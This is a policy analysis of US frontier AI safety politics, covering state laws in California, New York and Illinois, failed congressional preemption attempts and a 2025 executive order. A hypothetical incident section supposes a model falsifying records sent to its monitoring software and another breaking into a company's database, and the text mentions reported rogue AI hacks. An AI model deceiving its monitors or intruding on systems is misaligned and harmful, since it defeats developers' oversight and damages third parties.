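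Democrats may also leave if AI safety comes to look like a conservative cause. In September 2026 Allen told a right-wing audience in Dallas that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). A month later Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that combined export controls with visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Some prospective protesters had already raised concerns about the group's views on immigration and women's rights with the organizer of a New Jersey protest that Humans First co-hosted. Republicans, Democrats and people who disliked both parties still attended, and most attendees knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

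National figures have cooperated on AI without a shared platform. Sanders and Bannon both took part in a Washington summit that September (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Separate organizations for left and right could make such cooperation easier, as long as each keeps its other positions out of the joint demands. But the progressive half of Humans First was still becoming a separate group in the summer, after its leader had left, so the conservative half had a head start in defining what the name stood for.

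The November 2026 elections made the problem more urgent. Most of the Republican candidates backed by safety-minded donors lost, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), though many might have lost anyway, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Safety groups now need Democratic leaders to bring their bills to a vote. They still need Republicans, because Democrats will not have 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto bills.

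## Passing frontier safety laws in the states

While Congress stalled, state legislators imposed the first binding safety duties on frontier developers. In 2025 they introduced well over 1,000 AI bills on all topics and enacted more than 100, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Three states now have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

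Advocates needed laws in only a few states, because developers sell the same models nationwide. California had the most power over the companies, since most of the major ones are based there. A large developer could hardly leave the New York or Illinois market. All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, and lawmakers who wanted to lead on the subject. No safety group appears to have published a rule for choosing states. An interview introduction posted by Encode, which worked on the California and New York laws, describes its strategy as "taking many experimental swings", so opportunity probably mattered as much as planning.

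### The lesson of SB 1047

Besides requiring safety protocols and a way to shut models down, SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model caused death or damage could have owed up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for a repeat offense, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, The New Republic reported. Newsom vetoed it, but his message left room for a second attempt. In his second bill, State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, dropped the shutdown requirement and the penalties for harm, and asked companies to disclose how they managed catastrophic risk.

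### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group reported in June 2025. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener revised SB 53 based on its recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored this one, and more than 50 organizations registered support, including labor unions, Anthropic, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Support from the last two is modest evidence that child-safety groups, which Encode has helped, have also helped the frontier cause.

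The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they test for dangerous abilities, when they apply safeguards, how they protect model weights and how they manage risks from models they use internally. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

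Under California's SB 53, a company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for violating it. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The company can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

To meet opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed the bill before its final passage:

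- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They replaced the attorney general's power to update who is covered with yearly advice from the Department of Technology.
- They took contractors, such as outside testers, out of the whistleblower protections.
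- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to industry lobbying. The changes moved the bill toward what the companies wanted but did little to meet Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models and could miss smaller dangerous ones. SB 53 kept a threshold based on computing power and added one based on revenue, although the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size.

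The late changes weakened the whistleblower section most. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team can still report a violation of law under California's general whistleblower statute, but has weaker protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized this narrowing of who qualifies.

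### New York's RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores first drafted a bill that included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but amendments removed both before the legislature passed it in June 2025. Bores's office argued that New York labor law already covered most or all of the whistleblower section. The version that passed still barred a developer from releasing a model it had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

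Hochul then proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with California's. A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, and reports said Hochul threatened a veto unless legislators agreed to changes. In her memorandum on the bill, Hochul wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Technology lobbyists had argued that companies needed uniform state laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

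The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models. Fines fell by 90%, and the law no longer covers "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The sponsors also lost a test based on computing costs, which would have put more companies under the full rules. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) noted that a company can raise billions to train advanced models while earning little revenue.

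But they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules and is funded by fees on large developers. They also changed the duty to publish a framework, so that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, rather than how it "approaches" the risk, as in California. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026. Opponents of the law later spent heavily against Bores's campaign for Congress.

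### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. State Representative Daniel Didech had earlier introduced a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined frontier safety, chatbots, child protection and audits. SB 315, which Didech and State Senator Mary Edly-Allen championed, dealt only with frontier models. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026).

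OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315. This was a marked change for OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's SB 1047. After California passed SB 53, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat the company as compliant because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code. SB 53 was already in force by 2026, so most of the Illinois bill would have added little to OpenAI's work. OpenAI supported the bill despite its main new burden, the audits.

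An auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These rules protect against auditors who favor the developer, but the audit tests whether a company keeps its own promises, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

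### The three laws compared

The table follows the enacted California text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
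| What large developers publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including risk assessments | Same, with more detail in the framework | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
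| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who manage serious safety risks; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None in this law | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
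| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Only each state's attorney general can sue for these fines. All three laws also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

### How one incident would pass through the laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it for internal research. At 9 a.m. on Monday, May 1, 2028, engineers find strong signs that the model has been sending false records to the software that monitors it. Nobody had set this up as a test. On May 11 they confirm the deception and conclude that it seriously increased the risk of a catastrophe.

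All three laws count this as a critical safety incident, even though nobody was hurt, because the model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The company would have to act as follows:

1. **New York:** report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, May 4, since the engineers already had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred.
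2. **Illinois:** report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general by the same time.
3. **California:** report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The deadline is May 16 if discovery means finding the first signs, or May 26 if it means confirming them.

The public would not see any of these reports. The three states publish yearly summaries without company names, and the next summaries would be due in January 2029. In Illinois, the next audit would also examine whether the company had followed its own plan for handling incidents. If the company reported to none of the states, its fines for a first violation in each would total at most $3 million, or 0.15 percent of its annual revenue.

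Suppose the model had instead broken into another company's database and caused $40 million in damage, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone. None of the three laws would require the developer to report it. Apart from deception of this kind, the laws require reports only of incidents that involve death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which they define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

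### The first year of SB 53 and the bills that failed

This gap mattered within months, when the first hacks by rogue AI systems, including one involving OpenAI, fell outside SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called this a mistake. The amendments that limited some incidents to those causing actual harm may have widened the gap.

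Little other public evidence shows what the law has done. California's first yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so nobody outside the government can say how many companies have filed. No fine under the law appears to be public either. The published frameworks are weak evidence of the law's effect, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices before it passed. Its clearest contribution is making it harder for these companies to abandon those practices quietly.

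GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials some means of checking what they say. On this view, a narrow first law can still succeed if legislators use what they learn to improve it. California legislators may soon have a chance to do so with the Assure Act, a new bill that would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

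Other states have been slower. Similar bills were moving through the Michigan and Massachusetts legislatures in late 2025, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws. A Utah bill died after the White House opposed it, and Didech's combined bill in Illinois did not become law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill separate from SB 315, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This shows a risk in asking for transparency alone, since companies could offer disclosure in exchange for immunity. SB 315 contains no such shield and leaves existing legal rights in place.

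### Cost and the reach of state law

In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and more time to investigate incidents. They also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the risk assessments that companies sent to the state.

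The objection about fines is weak for the companies concerned, because fines depend on the severity of the violation and even the largest is no more than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The security objection is stronger, because an office that collects reports on dangerous models is an attractive target. SB 53 exempts these files from public-records requests and restricts access to staff who need them, but the law's usefulness depends on how well the state can protect the files.

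Opponents also say that states should not set national policy. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws called for a single national standard in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). So far the frontier laws are fairly consistent. They share most of their definitions, and each lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that state officials accept as equivalent. Illinois can accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

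But Thierer's objection to states governing one another's citizens applies even when the states' laws agree. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three states had "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", and only about a fifth of Americans live in those states. Supporters can answer that Congress is free to replace the standard and has not done so. Anthropic made a similar argument for SB 53. It preferred federal rules, but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

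### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to its own advantage. He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Anthropic stood to gain from SB 53. In its letter supporting the bill, the company wrote that it would "formalize practices" Anthropic already followed, so compliance would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that did not follow them. Anthropic also warned that, without the law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company that wants to keep its safeguards has both public-spirited and commercial reasons to want its rivals to have them too.

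The claim about startups is much weaker. A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, and one that trains no frontier model has no duties under it at all. The trade associations had the opposite complaint, that the bill left out small developers that could build dangerous models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nonprofits sponsored the bill, and Anthropic was only one of its many supporters. Anthropic's support probably made the bill easier to pass, but the charge does not explain why California legislators twice passed bills on frontier risk.

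### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand documents from some of its critics in 2025. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its conversion to a for-profit business, which Encode also opposed. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, while he was having dinner with his wife. In it, OpenAI demanded "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", according to The New Republic. OpenAI also subpoenaed other nonprofits, including the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53.

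OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate the group. Questions about Musk's money were obviously relevant to his lawsuit. The demand for documents about a state safety bill is much harder to justify as part of that case, which gives Calvin's accusation some support.

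The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, and the dispute brought Encode more attention than ever before. But answering a subpoena takes a small nonprofit time and money, and other groups may have noticed the risk of opposing a large company. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, also had to decide how hard to fight a company that Encode would need to negotiate with for years. By the following summer, OpenAI was supporting the Illinois bill that Encode's co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, called "the strongest AI safety law in the country".

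## Stopping Congress from overriding state laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In the summer they put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, and in the autumn they tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Either measure could have blocked the state laws on frontier models. Each had to get through a series of negotiations, rulings and votes, and opponents could stop it by winning at any one of those stages.

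### The moratorium in the House

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the budget bill on May 11, 2025 and approved it three days later, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and local governments from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal laws and, as the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explained, requirements that applied equally to comparable systems without AI.

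Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium in a letter to Congress. Few others had noticed it, and most of the opposition formed after the House had passed the bill. The bill passed by one vote, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. With that margin, Greene, who had not known the bill contained the moratorium, could have defeated the bill by voting against it.

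### Rewriting the ban to fit the budget rules

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if they are mainly about policy rather than the budget. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, judges each provision. If the moratorium failed this test, it would need 60 votes, which its supporters did not have.

The House had tied the ban to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its computer systems. Weil (2025) wrote in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that it "strains credulity" to call a ten-year ban on state laws a necessary condition of that spending. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on new broadband grants to the states.

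Many insiders still expected the parliamentarian to reject the revised moratorium. Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which was lobbying against the moratorium, told Obsolete that he had not expected "to fight this battle this early in the game". On June 21 she ruled that the new version complied. Five days later she reopened the question, and Cruz's side narrowed the text before she approved it again. Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* that the issue was settled.

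| Version | Length | How it would bind states | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Criminal laws; rules that treat AI like comparable technology |
| Senate, early to mid-June | 10 years | Condition on $500 million in new grants; possibly also on $42.5 billion in existing broadband funding, even for states that took no new money | Generally applicable laws |
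| Senate, late June | 10 years | States that took new money would also risk their share of the $42.5 billion | Generally applicable laws |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 29 | 5 years | Same condition | Also child online safety and rights to a person's name, voice and likeness, if the laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

Cruz's solution let a state keep its AI laws by refusing the money. That was easy for New York, whose total broadband grant equaled 0.3 percent of the state budget, but harder for Montana, whose grant equaled 22 percent. The states with the strongest reason to accept were therefore rural and often Republican, and advocates warned them that by taking a share of a $500 million fund, they could lose their share of a much larger one. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the link to broadband had backfired.

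### The five-year deal and the vote

A simple majority of senators can strike a provision from a reconciliation bill on the floor. Republicans held 53 seats, so opponents of the moratorium needed every Democrat and four Republicans. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reportedly gave the majority leader, John Thune, a letter that she, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had signed, asking him to remove the moratorium. Opponents worried that Thune could undo a successful vote with a "wraparound amendment", a late package of the majority's priorities that usually passes on party lines.

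To win Blackburn back, Cruz agreed with her on Sunday, June 29, to cut the ban to five years and exempt the kinds of law she cared about most. Critics pointed out that the condition about burdens on AI could cancel the exemptions. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee, gave the example of state limits on robocalls in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Such laws treat automatic dialing differently from dialing by hand, so they would not count as generally applicable.

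Advocacy groups warned that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists, and Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. She withdrew from the deal on Monday and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

The Senate then passed the budget bill itself 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and the House accepted the Senate's text two days later by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. With margins this thin, Republican leaders could not keep a provision that put any votes at risk. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing the moratorium had eliminated a major sticking point for some conservatives.

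### Who moved the votes

Besides the attorneys general, the opposition included 17 Republican governors, legislators from all 50 states and more than 140 civil society groups organized by Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy. Issue One, a political reform group, counted more than 60,000 grassroots advocates in its own campaign. Most of these people would have opposed the moratorium however Cruz wrote it, so the size of the opposition does little to explain what changed in the last two days.

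Blackburn changed her position. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) attributed this mainly to her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety. Child-safety advocates and the populist right both pressed her on the deal, and it is unclear from the record how much each influenced her. The populists also lobbied Trump. According to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), conservative activist Mike Davis said he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral while Sacks and Lutnick pushed for the moratorium. Thierer, who had first proposed a moratorium in 2024, told AP that Republican hostility toward large technology companies was "the differentiating factor".

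Safety groups were less visible. The Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation both lobbied against the ban, but Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, noted that almost nobody mentioned catastrophic risk aloud. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries about that risk, presumed concern about it had mattered in the background. He also thought all the important opposition had come from Republicans, which slightly overstates their role. Four Republicans could have done nothing without a united Democratic caucus, although the Democrats' votes were never much in doubt.

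### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) called the Senate's decision "a clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium. Opponents of preemption have cited the vote tally ever since, but it is a poor measure of how senators felt about preemption.

Neil Chilson, who supported the moratorium as head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute, said that Republican leaders had already lost when Blackburn left the deal. By his account, they then planned a 100 to 0 vote to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill, but Tillis prevented it. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win" for opponents. He had an interest in making his side's defeat look narrow, but other evidence supports him. Cruz voted to remove his own provision and said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish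 states that regulate AI shot down*. On the last night, one reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, one fewer than needed to remove it, although Davis said there were more.

The senators were also voting on a particular text. A Republican could oppose a long ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, or a threat to broadband funding, and still want Congress to set a national standard. The vote shows that the moratorium lacked a majority that night, but nobody can know by how much.

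### The attempt on the defense bill

Within days Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified two ways to try again, another reconciliation bill or a compromise between the parties. In November House leaders tried to attach preemption to a must-pass bill instead.

The leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees negotiate the final defense bill, and each chamber then votes on it. Supporters of preemption wanted the negotiators to add it to the final bill. But the committee leaders can refuse a provision that endangers their bill, and Senate Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes.

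On November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were looking for a way to include preemption, StateScoop reported. Trump publicly urged Congress to act the next day. By November 20, several drafts were circulating in Washington, ranging from limited preemption to language that mirrored California's SB 53, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). None became an official public text. A draft executive order against state laws had also leaked, which Leicht interpreted in *The Night Before Preemption* as a way to make Congress act.

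Both sides campaigned hard:

- Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors and executives, planned to spend $10 million in three weeks. Its nonprofit arm ran advertisements asking for national standards that would protect children and jobs and let American companies win.
- Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren asked fellow Democrats on November 20 to oppose the entire defense bill if it contained a moratorium. Their letter, published by Sen. Markey's office (2025), cited the 99 to 1 vote.
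- California's attorney general wrote to congressional leaders the next day, and a group of House members followed on November 26 with a letter released by Rep. Matsui's office (2025).
- State lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers also spoke out, according to MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

The White House tried to find wording that would preserve some state powers, but on December 2 Thune said that both sides were "kind of dug in". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Scalise conceded the same day that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Negotiators released the final bill without it.

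Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to the same coalition that had fought the moratorium. The coalition did make preemption harder to include, and the Democrats' threat was more credible because the Senate needed their votes. But the defense committees' leaders had been wary from the start and had their own bill to protect. Supporters also had only about two weeks to agree on a text that would satisfy technology companies, Republican governors and at least seven Democrats, so they might have run out of time even against weaker opposition.

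### The case for overriding state laws

The strongest argument for preemption is that complying with many state laws is a burden even if no single law is bad. A model is available in every state at once, so its developer has to study all the states' laws and often follow the strictest. Chilson counted 57 definitions of AI in state legislation. Even when two laws have nearly the same requirements, a company needs lawyers to determine whether each one covers its product and what counts as compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a patchwork of state rules would be "a real mess" and make it very difficult to offer services.

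These costs fall hardest on small firms, because a startup may need much the same legal advice as Google but has far less money to pay for it. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that complying on a "paper-thin budget" was a complete barrier to entry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers made similar arguments for the moratorium.

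Thierer's argument from interstate commerce also has precedents. Congress overrode state rules on airline rates, routes and services in 1978 and set national standards for food labels in 1990. State rules can be hard to undo once companies and regulators have built their practices around them, which gives Congress some reason to act before they spread.

Supporters add that delay would help China. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in Lawfare, argued that conflicting and costly state policies would undermine America's ability to compete, pointing to about 1,000 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute called the moratorium a pragmatic compromise that prioritized getting regulation right over passing it quickly.

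Some opponents of preemption accept much of the case for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) granted that preemption could in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development.

### What the state bills contain

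State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, about one in eight, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. In 2024, they introduced 634 and enacted 99. Only two of the laws governors signed in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Supporters of the moratorium cited a figure of 1,000 state AI bills. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000 AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that roughly 40 percent of them did not seem to be about AI. About 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers. Adler doubted that more than 40 or so bills proposed each year mattered for frontier development, and he expected most of those to fail. Dean Ball, while working for Trump's White House science office, also thought that only a few dozen of the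 1,000 were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

The count therefore greatly exaggerates the burden on frontier developers. It is less misleading for companies that sell chatbots or hiring software, because states have been more active in those areas. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by the startup lobbying group Engine, reports that the nearly 100 chatbot bills of 2026 came from 34 states. The small-company exemptions in the frontier laws don't protect a startup covered by one of these bills.

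There is little evidence of outright conflict between state laws. Obsolete's writer asked supporters to name two AI laws that required incompatible actions, and Chilson offered the 57 definitions but no example. Colorado requires companies to keep some hiring data and California lets people have their data deleted, but California's law allows a company to keep data when another law requires it. Complying with many different rules is still a real burden, though a smaller one than the word "conflicting" suggests.

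The comparison with China is even weaker. China regulates AI more strictly than the United States in many respects, and in June 2025 Chinese companies disabled image recognition in their chatbots during national college entrance exams. Yet Chinese companies were narrowing the gap with American ones at the time. California had 32 of the top 50 AI companies while passing more technology laws than most states, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2025). These examples make it hard to argue that a few state rules would decide the race, though they don't prove that regulation is harmless.

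LawAI objected mainly to the moratorium's timing and breadth. When Congress deregulated airlines, states kept their laws on pilot licensing, airport zoning and damaged luggage. The federal government and the states took decades to work out how to divide authority over electricity, as the technology changed. The moratorium would have settled that division for AI in advance, over almost the whole subject, without replacing the state rules with federal ones. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this "the worst of both worlds".

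Supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. Congress could have written them without a pause, and the privacy debate gives little reason for confidence that it would use the time. Companies warned of a patchwork of state laws when California passed its privacy law in 2018. State Senator Scott Wiener noted that six years later, Congress still had not passed a national privacy law. The case for a federal standard is good, but it supports overriding state laws only to the extent that Congress passes one.

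### Early signs of another attempt

The House committee took three days to approve the moratorium after releasing it, and the public part of the defense-bill fight lasted about two weeks. A group that waits for an official text will usually be too late. The attempts of 2025 had earlier signs:

- Companies ask for it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all requested preemption in their comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, about two months before the House text appeared. TechNet asked specifically for a moratorium.
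- Supporters start buying advertisements. American Edge, a group backed by Meta, planned a seven-figure campaign for the moratorium.
- A large bill nears its deadline, and leaders say they are looking for a "place" for preemption. Scalise was still using this phrase when he gave up on the defense bill.
- The ban comes with money or a popular cause. PYMNTS relayed a report that White House officials and House leaders had discussed slipping preemption into an online-safety package. In June 2026 Blackburn herself was negotiating a similar trade, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
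- The text exempts "generally applicable" laws. LawAI found little agreement on what this means, but a court would probably not apply it to SB 53, which singles out AI developers.

### What defense costs

Opponents of federal preemption have to stop every attempt, because a single success is enough for its supporters. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 and was still doing so in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This work takes time that small nonprofits could otherwise spend on their own bills.

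The July victory also damaged relationships needed to pass later bills. Axios reported that Blackburn's break with Cruz was likely to complicate bipartisan children's online safety bills, which had to go through Cruz's committee.

Mowshowitz saw a further problem with coalitions that form against a bad bill. Their members can object for different reasons, such as copyright, child safety or bias against conservatives, but to pass a good bill they have to agree on what it should do. In the moratorium fight, he heard nobody on either side offer a long-term plan for governing advanced AI. Leicht thought delay might even weaken safety groups. As more voters came to care about AI, politicians would have many popular measures to choose from and might pass over the narrow rules that matter for frontier models. He suggested that a compromise that required large concessions might be better than another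 postponement.

But the delay gave states time to pass their own laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the December defeat, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following year. By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 109 more AI laws, only slightly behind the pace of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Transformer expected the industry to have to concede far more in its next attempt. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national standard, so safety groups can ask for more in return, provided they know what they want.

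## Answering the executive order against state laws

Nine days after House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he argued that 50 sets of rules burden startups and that some state laws force "ideological bias" into models or reach beyond state borders.

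A president cannot cancel a state law. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a federal agency rule authorized by Congress can override one. Trump could only tell federal officials to sue states, withhold some money, and look for existing powers that might override state rules. Every state AI law remained in force the day after he signed the order. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized major news outlets for reporting otherwise.

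### The instructions and the carve-outs

| Agency | Instruction | Deadline | Statute cited in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | None |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b) |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states with laws on that list | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f) |
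| All agencies | Consider requiring states that receive discretionary grants not to pass or enforce conflicting AI laws | None | None |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45 |

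Section 8 of the order also told White House advisers to recommend a preemption law to Congress. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety
- computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI
- other topics, to be decided later.

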